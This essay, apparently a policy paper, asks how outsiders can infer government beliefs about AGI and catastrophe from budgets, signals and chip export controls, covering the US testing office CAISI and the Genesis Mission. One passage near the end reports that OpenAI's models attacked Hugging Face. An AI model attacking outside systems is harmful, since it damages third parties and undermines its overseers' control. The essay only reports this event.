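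For each stretch of freeway, the division chose one of several routes. As an invented example, suppose the choice is often between a cheaper route and a more expensive one that spares more houses. A single choice of the more expensive route could have many explanations. But if engineers across the state regularly pay an extra $40,000 to spare a house and rarely pay $60,000, they behave as if sparing a house were worth about $50,000. With enough choices, an analyst can estimate several such weights at once. McFadden examined how the division weighed costs against benefits, what value it implicitly put on indirect effects, and whether politics influenced the routes.

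He claimed only that the agency behaved as if it followed a rule. The weights might not match what any engineer had in mind. Similarly, a probability of catastrophe inferred from a budget might not be an estimate that any particular official holds.

Later, Fridstrom and Elvik (1997), in *The Barely Revealed Preference behind Road Investment Priorities*, studied how Norway's regional road administrators ranked competing projects. Costs and benefits had a statistically detectable but marginal influence on the rankings. This is a problem for the decision model above, because if road officials hardly weighed costs against benefits for ordinary roads, it is optimistic to assume that ministers do so for AI catastrophe.

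With good enough data, researchers can detect the political motive. *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* (2023) examines California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in a 2008 referendum. The paper uses an economic model to estimate what each neighbourhood would gain from the line, and finds that people who stood to gain more were more likely to support it. It then compares the planned network with alternative designs and finds that planners who ignored politics would have put the stations closer to the big, dense cities, where votes were harder to sway. It concludes that the actual planners put a strong weight on winning support.

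AI policy lacks almost all the conditions that made these studies possible. A highway division picks hundreds of routes, but a government decides only once or twice whether to found an AI testing office, and a new administration with other priorities may make the second decision. The routes that planners rejected are on record with their estimated costs, while the AI measures that a cabinet rejected may only have been discussed in conversation. Engineers can also estimate how much time a freeway will save, but nobody has measured what share of the risk of catastrophe a testing office removes. In the worked example, a hundredfold difference in the assumed share moved the threshold from 0.1% to 10%.

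### Signals that cost something

A single act can still be informative if it is a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader sinks costs by paying up front, for instance by mobilising troops. He ties his hands by making it damaging to back down later, for instance by making a public promise that voters will punish him for breaking.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two types of signal differ in when the government takes a loss and in whether that loss depends on what it does next. The other combinations of these differences give two more types.

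| | Owed whatever the government does | Depends on what the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: a payment nobody can recover | Reducible cost: bomb shelters, which repay part of their price if war comes |
| Paid later | Installment cost: the upkeep of a foreign nuclear base | Tied hands: a public promise that is costly to break |

Most real signals mix these types. Mobilising troops costs money immediately, makes a government more likely to win a war, and embarrasses it if it backs down. Upkeep can cost more than the initial outlay. Quek estimates that building nuclear storage at existing air bases would cost $384 million in total, while upkeep of a single base with 20 warheads would cost roughly $260 million a year. By the same logic, a permanent budget line for AI testing is better evidence of commitment than a one-off grant equal to one year of that funding.

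In Quek's experiments, all four types of cost (sunk, tied-hands, installment and reducible) made a signal more credible when the cost was high. When the cost was low, only reducible costs made a signal more credible than one that cost nothing. These results concern what observers believe, and observers may be wrong. But they suggest that a small safety budget does little to convince observers that a government takes safety seriously.

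Fearon and Quek mainly wanted to know whether a state would fight for something, which is a question about what it wants. A costly act shows that a government is determined, but its determination may have nothing to do with AGI, as with the CHIPS Act.

A government may also act to impress observers rather than because of what it believes. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. An actor sends signals to influence observers, and can often do so with little effort. Observers trust indices because they are too hard to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is. A minister's speech on AGI is a signal. A confidential instruction to prepare the civil service for mass unemployment would be closer to an index, because nobody would write it to impress outsiders.

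In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for something like an index in public documents. They ran software that detects AI-written text on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. The software flagged almost nothing in documents from 2021. In those from 2026, it flagged an average of 5% of the text in the American documents and 7% in the Chinese ones. The highest share, 13%, came from the Chinese internet regulator that writes many of the country's generative AI rules. The software found no sign of AI-written text in White House science office releases.

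Atkinson and O'Bryan call AI use in government documents revealed behaviour rather than stated intent, though they warn that detectors are fallible and that the results may reflect the habits of clerks more than those of policymakers. Even a perfect detector would measure only use, not belief, since an official who drafts press releases with a chatbot may think of it as a better typewriter. Governments that know outsiders are measuring their AI use can also edit their documents to look more or less advanced, so the index may reflect how they want to be seen.

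### How could a government prove that it would hold back?

The difficulties are greatest when a government wants others to believe that it would not use a powerful technology. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which the United States is about to get AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, well before anyone else. Rivals might fear that the United States would use this AI to destroy them as states, which Patell and Guest call trampling, and they might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. The United States would then have a strong interest in convincing them that it did not intend to trample them.

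Sunk costs can't show rivals that an American government is restrained. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a restrained government gains 10 from being trusted, because it avoids an attack. An aggressive one gains 60, because it avoids the attack and then gets a further 50 by dominating its rivals. Rivals learn nothing from any sunk cost that the restrained government would accept, because the aggressive one would accept it too. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

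Tying hands is not much better, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may have no way to punish a country that has outgrown them. Reducible costs look more promising to Patell and Guest. The United States could place assets in escrow, lose them if it broke its commitment and recover them if it kept it. This would work only if the assets were worth more to the United States than world domination.

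A rival also has to worry about who will be in charge later. It may trust the current president and still fear the next one, or fear that the current one will change once nobody can stop him.

The surest method would be to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI systems that can't design decisive weapons or that always refuse to. But developers don't know how to make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also need proof that no secret system existed, which might mean letting them track large amounts of American computing power.

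Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would abuse one. Several imperfect measures together might then keep those rivals from attacking.

If Washington did adopt such measures, outsiders could still misread its beliefs. Patell and Guest's argument for restraint holds even if decisive advantage is impossible, as long as rivals fear it. An American escrow fund would therefore mainly be evidence of what American officials thought Chinese or Russian officials believed.

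Rivals can also mistake whose actions they are watching. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers responding to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Weighing an action

An action rarely proves that officials hold a particular belief. How much it should change an outsider's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the action if officials hold the belief, divided by its probability if they don't.

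Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that officials expect AGI soon, and the government then halves the budget of its AI testing office. The analyst guesses that officials would do this with probability 0.2 if they expected AGI soon and 0.5 if they didn't. Out of 100 governments like this one, 30 would expect AGI soon, and 6 of those would halve the budget. Of the other 70, 35 would halve it. So 6 of the 41 governments that halved the budget would expect AGI soon, and the analyst's estimate falls from 30% to about 15%.

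People will disagree about the guesses behind the likelihood ratio of 0.4, and writing them down makes clear what the disagreement is about. Perhaps officials who expect AGI soon also expect the companies to do the testing, so the probability that their government makes this cut should be 0.4 instead of 0.2. Then 12 of the 47 governments that made this cut would expect AGI soon, and the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 26%.

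Several actions can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Three independent cuts with the original probabilities would lower the analyst's estimate below 3%. If one budget director ordered all three in a single decision, they should count as one cut.

This method also explains why inaction is weak evidence where action is hard. Suppose a government that expects AGI soon has a 5% chance of getting a major AI law through its legislature in a given year, and one that doesn't has a 1% chance. If a law passes, the analyst should raise his probability that the government expects AGI soon from 30% to about 68%. If no law passes, which is very likely either way, he should lower it only to about 29%.

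Inaction is stronger evidence about belief when the action is easy. A minister can commission a study of AGI with a signature. If 90% of ministers who expected AGI soon would do so, and 50% of other ministers would, then a minister's failure to commission one should lower an analyst's probability that the minister expects AGI soon from 30% to about 8%. The 90% may be too high, however, since governments neglect even pandemics.

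### Before and after a shock

An outsider can learn more from changes in policy than from the level of spending or regulation. The level reflects things that have little to do with AI, such as how a country budgets and how much it usually leaves to industry. These may explain why the American testing office is smaller than the British one, but they change little from year to year, so they wouldn't explain a sudden tripling of the American office's budget.

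Suppose a government in the decision model refuses a measure in March and accepts the same measure in June. If *r*, *L* and *c* haven't changed, *p* must have risen. The outsider can infer this without knowing the values of *r*, *L* and *c*, but he can't tell how high *p* is.

The weak point is the assumption that nothing else changed. A shock that frightens officials usually frightens voters too, which makes it politically easier to act. After a widely reported AI accident, a government could pass a law it had resisted for years without changing its own estimate of the risk. Officials might also learn from the accident that a measure works better than they had thought, which raises *r*.

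The most informative reactions follow shocks that specialists notice and the public doesn't, because public pressure is a poor explanation for them. An example would be a defence ministry that had ignored AI safety but began hiring AI safety researchers a month after a new model did something alarming in a technical test. A lack of response would also be informative, once the ministry had had time to respond. Governments that budget once a year can't react to a June shock with new money until the next budget, and by then other events could also explain the spending.

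### What do they know that we don't?

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas asked how outsiders could tell that AGI had come within reach of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. They proposed using the behaviour of governments and laboratories to detect knowledge that those institutions keep to themselves.

Spending more money doesn't always speed up a project. Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had spent 40% of its national income on nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide the problem into pieces for engineers to work on. By 1942 physicists knew how. Levin and Maas call the equivalent stage in AGI development a runway, and a state's attempt to take advantage of it a sprint. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP at their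 peak, which would be roughly $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy.

Laboratories keep their research private and governments classify theirs, so Levin and Maas suggest watching what they do. If scientists at a top laboratory admit they wouldn't know how to spend a vastly larger budget, the runway is probably not in sight. If a laboratory suddenly seeks much more money, it has probably found a use for it. A government that abruptly makes its AI policy more nationalistic, or puts opaque funding into partnerships with private companies, may think that the runway has arrived. Levin and Maas say that when credible actors with inside information make unusual changes like these, others should ask what those actors know that they don't.

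Levin and Maas applied the test to their own time. In 2020 no AI laboratory had a budget of even several billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research. Almost none of the leading laboratories or researchers presented a full engineering plan for AGI. There were no credible rumours of a secret American or Chinese sprint, and Levin and Maas thought AI research was open enough that such a project would have started some. In their view, the simplest explanation was that the field had not yet reached the runway.

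Levin and Maas were cautious about this conclusion, and their own cases show why. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, in pursuit of what they say we would now call AGI. DARPA misjudged how close the goal was, and an outsider who took the spending as a sign of special knowledge would have been wrong. Inaction can mislead too. Levin and Maas took seriously the possibility that the field was already on the runway in 2020, because simply making models bigger might be enough, and that governments hadn't noticed, which would be consistent with their inaction.

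The signals were not independent either. Investors judge AI partly by what laboratories tell them, and governments watch both. When laboratories, investors and governments all hold back, they may be acting on one opinion that has spread among them.

Another problem with the signs for governments is that they also appear for other reasons. American AI policy became more nationalistic after 2020, partly because companies lobbied about China. The government also funded new partnerships. Patell and Guest mention Pentagon awards in 2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Even if the ceiling applied to each company separately, the total would be about 1% of the cost of one year of a sprint. An analyst who waited for a nationalistic turn and new partnerships would have seen both by 2025 and still not known whether the government thought AGI was near.

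Misreading an action could also be dangerous. Levin and Maas expect that a state that thinks it can sprint to AGI will assume its rivals can too, and will start immediately in case they do. If Beijing mistook an ordinary American industrial programme for the start of a sprint, it might begin its own, and American analysts would then have to explain a real change in Chinese behaviour.

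## What does public spending on AI and AI safety imply?

One American programme can have several budgets at once, which makes government spending harder to measure than it looks. The White House requests a sum from Congress. Congress may pass an authorisation, a law that permits spending up to some limit but provides no money. It provides the money in a separate law, an appropriation. The agency then hires people and signs contracts, often more slowly than it planned. Each figure is therefore evidence of different people's beliefs.

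### The figures

CAISI, the American office that tests advanced AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement standards agency. It received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 (which start on 1 October of the previous year), according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 figure was an upper limit. Federal Budget IQ, a newsletter on federal spending, quotes lawmakers' instructions to NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million of that on CAISI.

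| Programme | Kind of figure | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Appropriation | Fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | $10 million a year |
| CAISI | Loan from a federal technology fund | Two years | $10 million in total |
| CAISI | White House request | Fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| CAISI | Authorisation in a House bill, not yet law | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year |
| CAISI | Amendment to that bill, withdrawn in June 2026 | Same years | $100 million a year |
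| UK AISI | Annual budget, estimated from press comparisons | 2026 | $80–90 million |
| US export control bureau | Appropriation | Fiscal 2026 | $235 million |
| US export control bureau | Senate committee draft | Fiscal 2027 | $414 million |
| Genesis Mission | Commitments by about 15 agencies | Announced July 2026 | Over $5 billion |
| Pentagon AI programmes | Request | Fiscal 2024 | $1.8 billion |

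The Pentagon figure is the oldest in the table, and it covers military uses of AI, not safety. The European Union's AI Office is not in the table because its total cost would not be comparable with CAISI's. The office both enforces the EU's AI law and promotes European AI, and it is part of a larger Commission department.

Official documents differ slightly on the 2027 request for CAISI. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, gives $27 million, while Gates and Szakal's slides, *NIST Budget Update* (2026), show CAISI growing from $11 million to $28 million. NIST asked for $17 million more for AI than in 2026, with $16.053 million to expand CAISI and $0.947 million for routine adjustments. Adding both to CAISI's $10 million gives $27 million. The slides probably count the adjustments twice, once in the $11 million starting figure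 and again in the increase.

Congress had still not settled the 2027 appropriation by mid-November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was working from a draft bill dated 12 November. Its summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and does not mention CAISI. The House version would give NIST about $1.3 billion, but Gates and Szakal do not give a CAISI figure for it.

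The two press comparisons with Britain differ because only one includes the loan in CAISI's funding. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million appropriation and reported that CAISI's budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of the loan, for a total of $15 million for the year, and gives the British institute "almost six times" the American funding. A British budget of about $85 million would be 8.5 times the smaller figure and 5.7 times the larger one, so both comparisons can be right.

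Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's, so Britain spends about 45 to 70 times as much relative to national income. This ratio exaggerates the difference in effort, because testing a model costs about the same in a small country as in a large one.

### A bigger request and a quieter office

The 2027 request is the best evidence that the White House thinks CAISI should get more money. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists only one programme increase in the entire agency, which would triple CAISI's budget and fund 34 new posts. Nearly everything else would be cut, including quantum research by about $30 million and biotechnology by about $20 million. NIST's total budget would fall by 54%, or by about 28% leaving out one-off projects that members of Congress had added.

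The reasons given for the increase have little to do with catastrophe. According to the House Science Committee, the expansion is meant to speed up global adoption of American AI and strengthen America's "technological and marketplace dominance". About $11 million would fund evaluations of the abilities, weaknesses and security threats of American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would fund researching and publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, and promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five priorities for CAISI, all of which an official who thought AGI was decades away could support: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

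But CAISI's testing does cover some dangers that could cause mass deaths, including chemical and biological threats, according to Gates and Szakal. Supporters of more funding also tend to emphasise competition, whatever they fear. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. One of them was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI. In their letter, the organisations mention potential risks and protecting the public, but they argue mostly from American competitiveness and never mention catastrophe. People justify spending in terms they think appropriators will pay for, so the stated purpose of a budget line is also chosen strategically.

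The administration's treatment of CAISI also fits poorly with its request. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. According to Transformer, observers attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, two months after asking Congress for money to publish more of them. Members of Congress began asking why in August. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also acting as CAISI's director.

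The people who requested more money for CAISI may not be the ones who stopped it from publishing its results. Budget officials had to finish the request by April, while whoever stopped publication acted after that spring's argument over Anthropic's models. Or one group may have wanted CAISI to grow but keep its results private, because it regarded them as security information. Either way, a bigger budget does not mean that the White House wants the public to know what CAISI finds.

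### Five billion dollars for science

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has a few hundred times as much funding as CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced the $5 billion on 22 July 2026. Much of this is not new money. The programme had no defined budget when it started in November 2025, and the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies while total federal research funding is due to fall (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). It will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities. By July the programme had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

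Moving money from other science to AI is a harder choice than adding new money, because some researchers lose grants. It is good evidence that the White House expects AI to make research more productive, but poor evidence that it expects AGI, since an official could make the same decision after seeing existing tools predict the shapes of proteins. The sum is also too small for a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Even if agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, that would be about 6% of Levin and Maas's $80 billion.

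Comparing the budgets of Genesis and CAISI shows what officials want more clearly than what they expect. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and someone who put it at 0.1% could both want faster drug discovery. The funding gap would be good evidence of what officials expect only if we knew how much a further $100 million would achieve in each programme, and nobody has measured that for CAISI.

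### Did the EU budget for human-level AI?

In July 2025, two months after Ursula von der Leyen's prediction about human-level AI, the Commission proposed an EU budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. The proposal includes a European Competitiveness Fund of about €400 billion, with roughly €50 billion for digital technologies. Digital spending would rise sharply, but the largest share would still go to national and regional plans that combine farm subsidies and aid to poorer regions.

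If Commission officials had planned around her sentence, one would expect the budget to include, for example, money for workers displaced by human-level AI or forecasts of national income that allowed for it. The war in Ukraine and Europe's weak record in technology better explain the proposal's main features. A digital fund of that size makes sense for a Commission that thinks Europe is behind in chips and cloud computing, whatever it thinks of AGI.

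She used the prediction to argue for a budget that could respond to surprises, and the Commission did propose fewer separate programmes and more freedom to move money between them. But a pandemic and an energy crisis had already given officials enough reason to want flexibility. The proposal would probably have looked much the same if she had never heard the forecasts of Altman, Amodei and Huang.

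### How much would a rational government spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tried to calculate what a society should spend. He begins with Covid-19, when by his estimate the United States effectively spent about 4% of its GDP, in lost economic activity, to deal with a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. Many experts put the risk from advanced AI over the next decade at least that high, so Jones suggests that a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile.

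He also uses the value of a statistical life, the sum regulators use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists estimate it largely from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs, and American agencies use about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than America's annual GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to about 5% of GDP a year.

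In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and measures that reduce the risk. Spending on safety means consuming less now in exchange for a better chance of being alive to consume later. Stripped to its essentials, the trade-off works as follows. Let *x* be what each person contributes, *δ*(*x*) the probability of catastrophe at that level of spending, and *V* the value of a life in dollars. People should keep spending until

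−*δ*′(*x*) × *V* = 1

Here −*δ*′(*x*) is the amount by which one more dollar per person lowers the risk. If *V* is $10 million, the last dollar spent per person should lower each person's risk of death by one in ten million. If even the first dollar lowers the risk by less than that, people should spend nothing.

The best level of spending on AI safety depends heavily on how effective the money is, and it can rise and then fall as effectiveness drops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 1% and that spending can remove at most half of it, with diminishing returns. If $500 per person removes about two-thirds of the removable risk, the best level of spending is around $2,300 per person. If it takes $5,000 to do that, the best level rises to about $11,500. If it takes $50,000, the best level is zero. So a government that spends little may think that safety is too expensive to buy,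 or that a small budget is enough.

Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified, even if people place no value on future generations. That would be around $300 billion a year in the United States. CAISI's appropriation is about a thirty-thousandth of that.

The Covid benchmark is imperfect evidence of what governments will pay. Much of the 4% of GDP lost came from people choosing to stay at home, and some from the disease itself. No legislature voted to spend that much on avoiding infection. Voters could also see hospitals filling up, which made emergency measures politically possible. They would have no such evidence before an AI catastrophe, and it is not obvious what safety work a government could buy with $300 billion next year. Levin and Maas's argument about physics in 1932 also applies, since money cannot speed up research that nobody yet knows how to divide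 into tasks.

### Running the model backwards

Jones calculates spending from risk, so an outsider who wants to know what officials believe has to reverse the calculation. The crudest way is to scale down from Covid. If 4% of GDP is the response to a 0.3% risk of death, then $10 million, or about 0.00003% of GDP, is the response to a risk of roughly 1 in 40 million. Taken literally, this would mean that the American government puts the average citizen's risk of death from AI at that level, which is below the risk from lightning.

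That figure is not credible, because the calculation assumes that CAISI's money reduces AI risk as effectively as lockdowns reduced Covid deaths. A better question is what officials must think if they refuse a specific increase. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have given CAISI an extra $90 million a year. At $10 million per life, a catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 quadrillion, not counting the rest of the world. The simple decision model then gives the highest probability of catastrophe at which refusing the money makes sense. The last column gives the same threshold for the $300 billion programme that Jones's conclusion would support.

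| Share of the risk that a year's spending removes | Refusing $90 million implies a risk below | Refusing $300 billion implies a risk below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 3.8 million | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1% | 1 in 380,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 3,800 | 9 in 10 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 38 | Nothing |

What a budget implies about officials' beliefs depends on how much risk we assume extra spending would remove. If an extra $90 million would remove 1% of the risk, officials must either see almost no danger or not be weighing costs and benefits. If it would remove only a millionth of the risk, officials with the same budget could put the probability of catastrophe at 2%.

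The $90 million column is still some evidence against the view that officials are seriously frightened. Spending that little would be worthwhile even if CAISI reduced the risk only slightly. To think otherwise, an official who put the risk at 5% would have to believe that $90 million of testing removes less than about one two-millionth of it. But this calculation assumes that officials value every American life at $10 million when they write a budget, and there is little sign that they do. Norway's road planners hardly weighed costs against benefits even when they had good estimates of both.

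The calculation also depends on what counts as safety spending. If keeping advanced chips from China gives people more time to make AI safe, as Buchanan thought, then the export control bureau's budget belongs in the total. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the bureau's 2026 appropriation at $235 million, after a 25% increase. Including it makes the government's apparent safety effort more than 20 times larger. Company spending on safety should count as well, since officials have less reason to fund work that companies already do.

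### Why is safety spending so low?

Disbelief in catastrophe is only one of several possible explanations for a $10 million budget, and each would lead us to expect different evidence elsewhere.

If budget inertia is the reason, CAISI's upper limit should hardly move whatever happens in AI, and other new spending at NIST should be equally hard to get. The limit has stayed at $10 million through a change of president, a change of name for the institute and several generations of models. But appropriators found money for other things. They raised NIST's total by about $690 million for 2026, of which about $663 million, or 66 times CAISI's limit, went to projects that individual members of Congress had requested. The Senate draft for 2027 would raise the export control bureau's budget by about three-quarters. Inertia therefore explains why CAISI's budget stays the same when nobody powerful pushes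 for it, but it doesn't explain why nobody powerful does.

Inertia also does not explain the White House's request, though requests poorly predict what Congress will do. For 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by about 57%, but lawmakers' deal cut it by nearly 4%, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

If limits on government pay made hiring difficult, we would expect unfilled posts and unspent money. Kratsios blamed pay at the July hearing, where he told Obernolte that people able to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. NIST's accounts offer some support. In fiscal 2025 the programme that includes its AI work had 385 posts but staff time equal to only about 319 full-time jobs, and it committed about $139 million of its $154 million. Those figures also cover quantum research and biotechnology,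 so they don't show that CAISI in particular was short of recruits.

Two facts suggest that pay isn't the main reason. CAISI took a loan, which it would have had little reason to do if it couldn't use the money it already had. The British institute, which also has to recruit experts into government, has more than three times as many staff. Congress could also relax the pay limits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), Obernolte's bill, would let CAISI pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president's salary. He offered an amendment to remove the 15-person cap but withdrew it, saying that the right number was not yet clear.

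Officials who think that companies should pay for safety would keep the public budget small and rely on promises and private auditors. The voluntary accord of September 2026, for which Trump asked the companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing", fits this view well, as does the lack of any announced way to check that they keep their promises. The request for $27 million and OpenAI's appeal to policymakers to give CAISI more money fit it less well. OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for a much larger public testing office if it expected one to hurt it, so the appeal suggests that the money is either welcome or harmless to the company. It is plausibly harmless, because the bill gives CAISI no regulatory powers.

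The money might also be in classified budgets. If so, we would expect a small public office alongside growing activity in the intelligence agencies, and there is some public evidence of this. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* reports that a House committee approved a bill that would increase spending on access to the most advanced models for intelligence and cyber operations, and expand the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency. The White House has also asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally, the Associated Press found, and Trump put his intelligence director in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. If safety work now happens in the intelligence agencies, CAISI's budget is weak evidence of how worried officials are. But access to models for spying is a use of AI rather than a way to prevent catastrophe,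 and outsiders can't see how much of the classified money goes to each.

Some officials may doubt that more money would help, which in the decision model means a low value for effectiveness. They could doubt this even if they think highly of CAISI's staff, whom Transformer describes as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Nobody in government or the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, and officials largely bypassed it when they restricted Anthropic's models in 2026. A larger budget would then produce better reports that officials and companies could still ignore. The British institute also tests American models and has an agreement to share research with CAISI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for recent models lists several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. An American official could reasonably conclude that Britain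 is already paying for the testing.

There is also a case that what CAISI lacks is money. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that signed the April letter, writes that briefings for policymakers are infrequent and sanitised. It says that important questions, such as whether AI systems already used on classified government networks have exploitable weaknesses, go unanswered because nobody has the resources to answer them. IFP wants CAISI to grow, but its complaint is specific enough for the government to check.

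Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and thought CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million, but he said he withdrew his amendment because nobody could yet say how much it required. Transformer's sources instead cite a House rule that prevented lawmakers from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Under either explanation, the amendment's failure is not evidence that members think AI is safe. Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it.

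The remaining explanation is disbelief. Officials who thought AI was mostly hype would have no reason to make CAISI the one growing programme in a shrinking agency, so the 2027 request is strong evidence against that view in the White House. Officials who think AI is powerful but unlikely to cause a catastrophe might well ask for $27 million to test Chinese models and check American ones for security flaws. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reported that the same request would have cut about $707 million from the government's main civilian cyberdefence agency. That cut is 44 times the increase for CAISI and is hard to reconcile with serious worry about AI-driven hacking, but it may have nothing to do with AI, since the White House had tried to shrink the same agency a year earlier.

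Kratsios's remark that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" bears on some of these explanations, because he is the president's chief science official and didn't suggest that companies should do the testing instead or that more money would be wasted. But he named no figure, he was answering a friendly question from the author of CAISI's bill, and his administration had already asked for the increase. An official who feared catastrophe would probably have said the same thing, as would one who only wanted to beat China. If 80% of officials who feared catastrophe and 70% of those who only wanted to beat China would say it, an analyst who started with a 30% probability that Kratsios feared catastrophe should raise it to about 33%.

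The timing of the remark might have made it more informative, because Kratsios spoke the day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Obernolte cited the attack as proof that CAISI's work was urgent. By November CAISI still had $10 million a year, but this is weak evidence of how officials reacted, because the White House had written the 2027 request before the attack and Congress had not finished its spending bills. The 2028 request, which agencies were preparing over the summer and autumn of 2026, is the first that could fully reflect what officials learned from the attack. If the White House asks for hundreds of millions of dollars for testing, inertia will be a poor explanation for the request. If it asks for $27 million again, the attack probably did little to change its view of what CAISI is for.

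## What did the American controls on AI chips reveal?

Export controls should be better evidence of what officials expect than a testing office's budget, because they cost American companies sales. AI developers train their models on thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. In 2022 the United States began blocking China from buying these chips. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% that year to 13% in 2024, according to The Wire China. Nvidia's revenue from China still almost tripled over that period, but its sales elsewhere grew even faster.

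The US government has since agreed to allow some of the chips to be exported again. This does not necessarily mean that the officials who tightened the controls expected superintelligence soon and that those who loosened them did not.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In August 2022 the Commerce Department privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its two flagship AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. On 7 October the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and machines for making them. The rule also set a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse a licence application unless there is a special reason to grant it.

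Nvidia responded by designing two modified chips for China, the A800 and the H800. The bureau banned both in October 2023 and extended the controls to Chinese companies' facilities abroad. In December 2024 it further restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

On 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office, the bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also controlled the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

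Trump's officials had meanwhile tightened the controls on China itself by halting sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, dates the halt to April 2025 and its reversal to three months later. By August the government was asking Nvidia and its competitor AMD for 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for allowing the sales.

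On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the Biden controls, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China.

The detailed conditions followed on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now decide case by case on chips with a total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of computing power, below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that 750 H200s have a combined TPP of 12 million, or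 about 16,000 each.

A company may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. It must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders, that the chips are not for military use and that an independent American laboratory will test them. The government collects its 25% through a separate tariff. That tariff has the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

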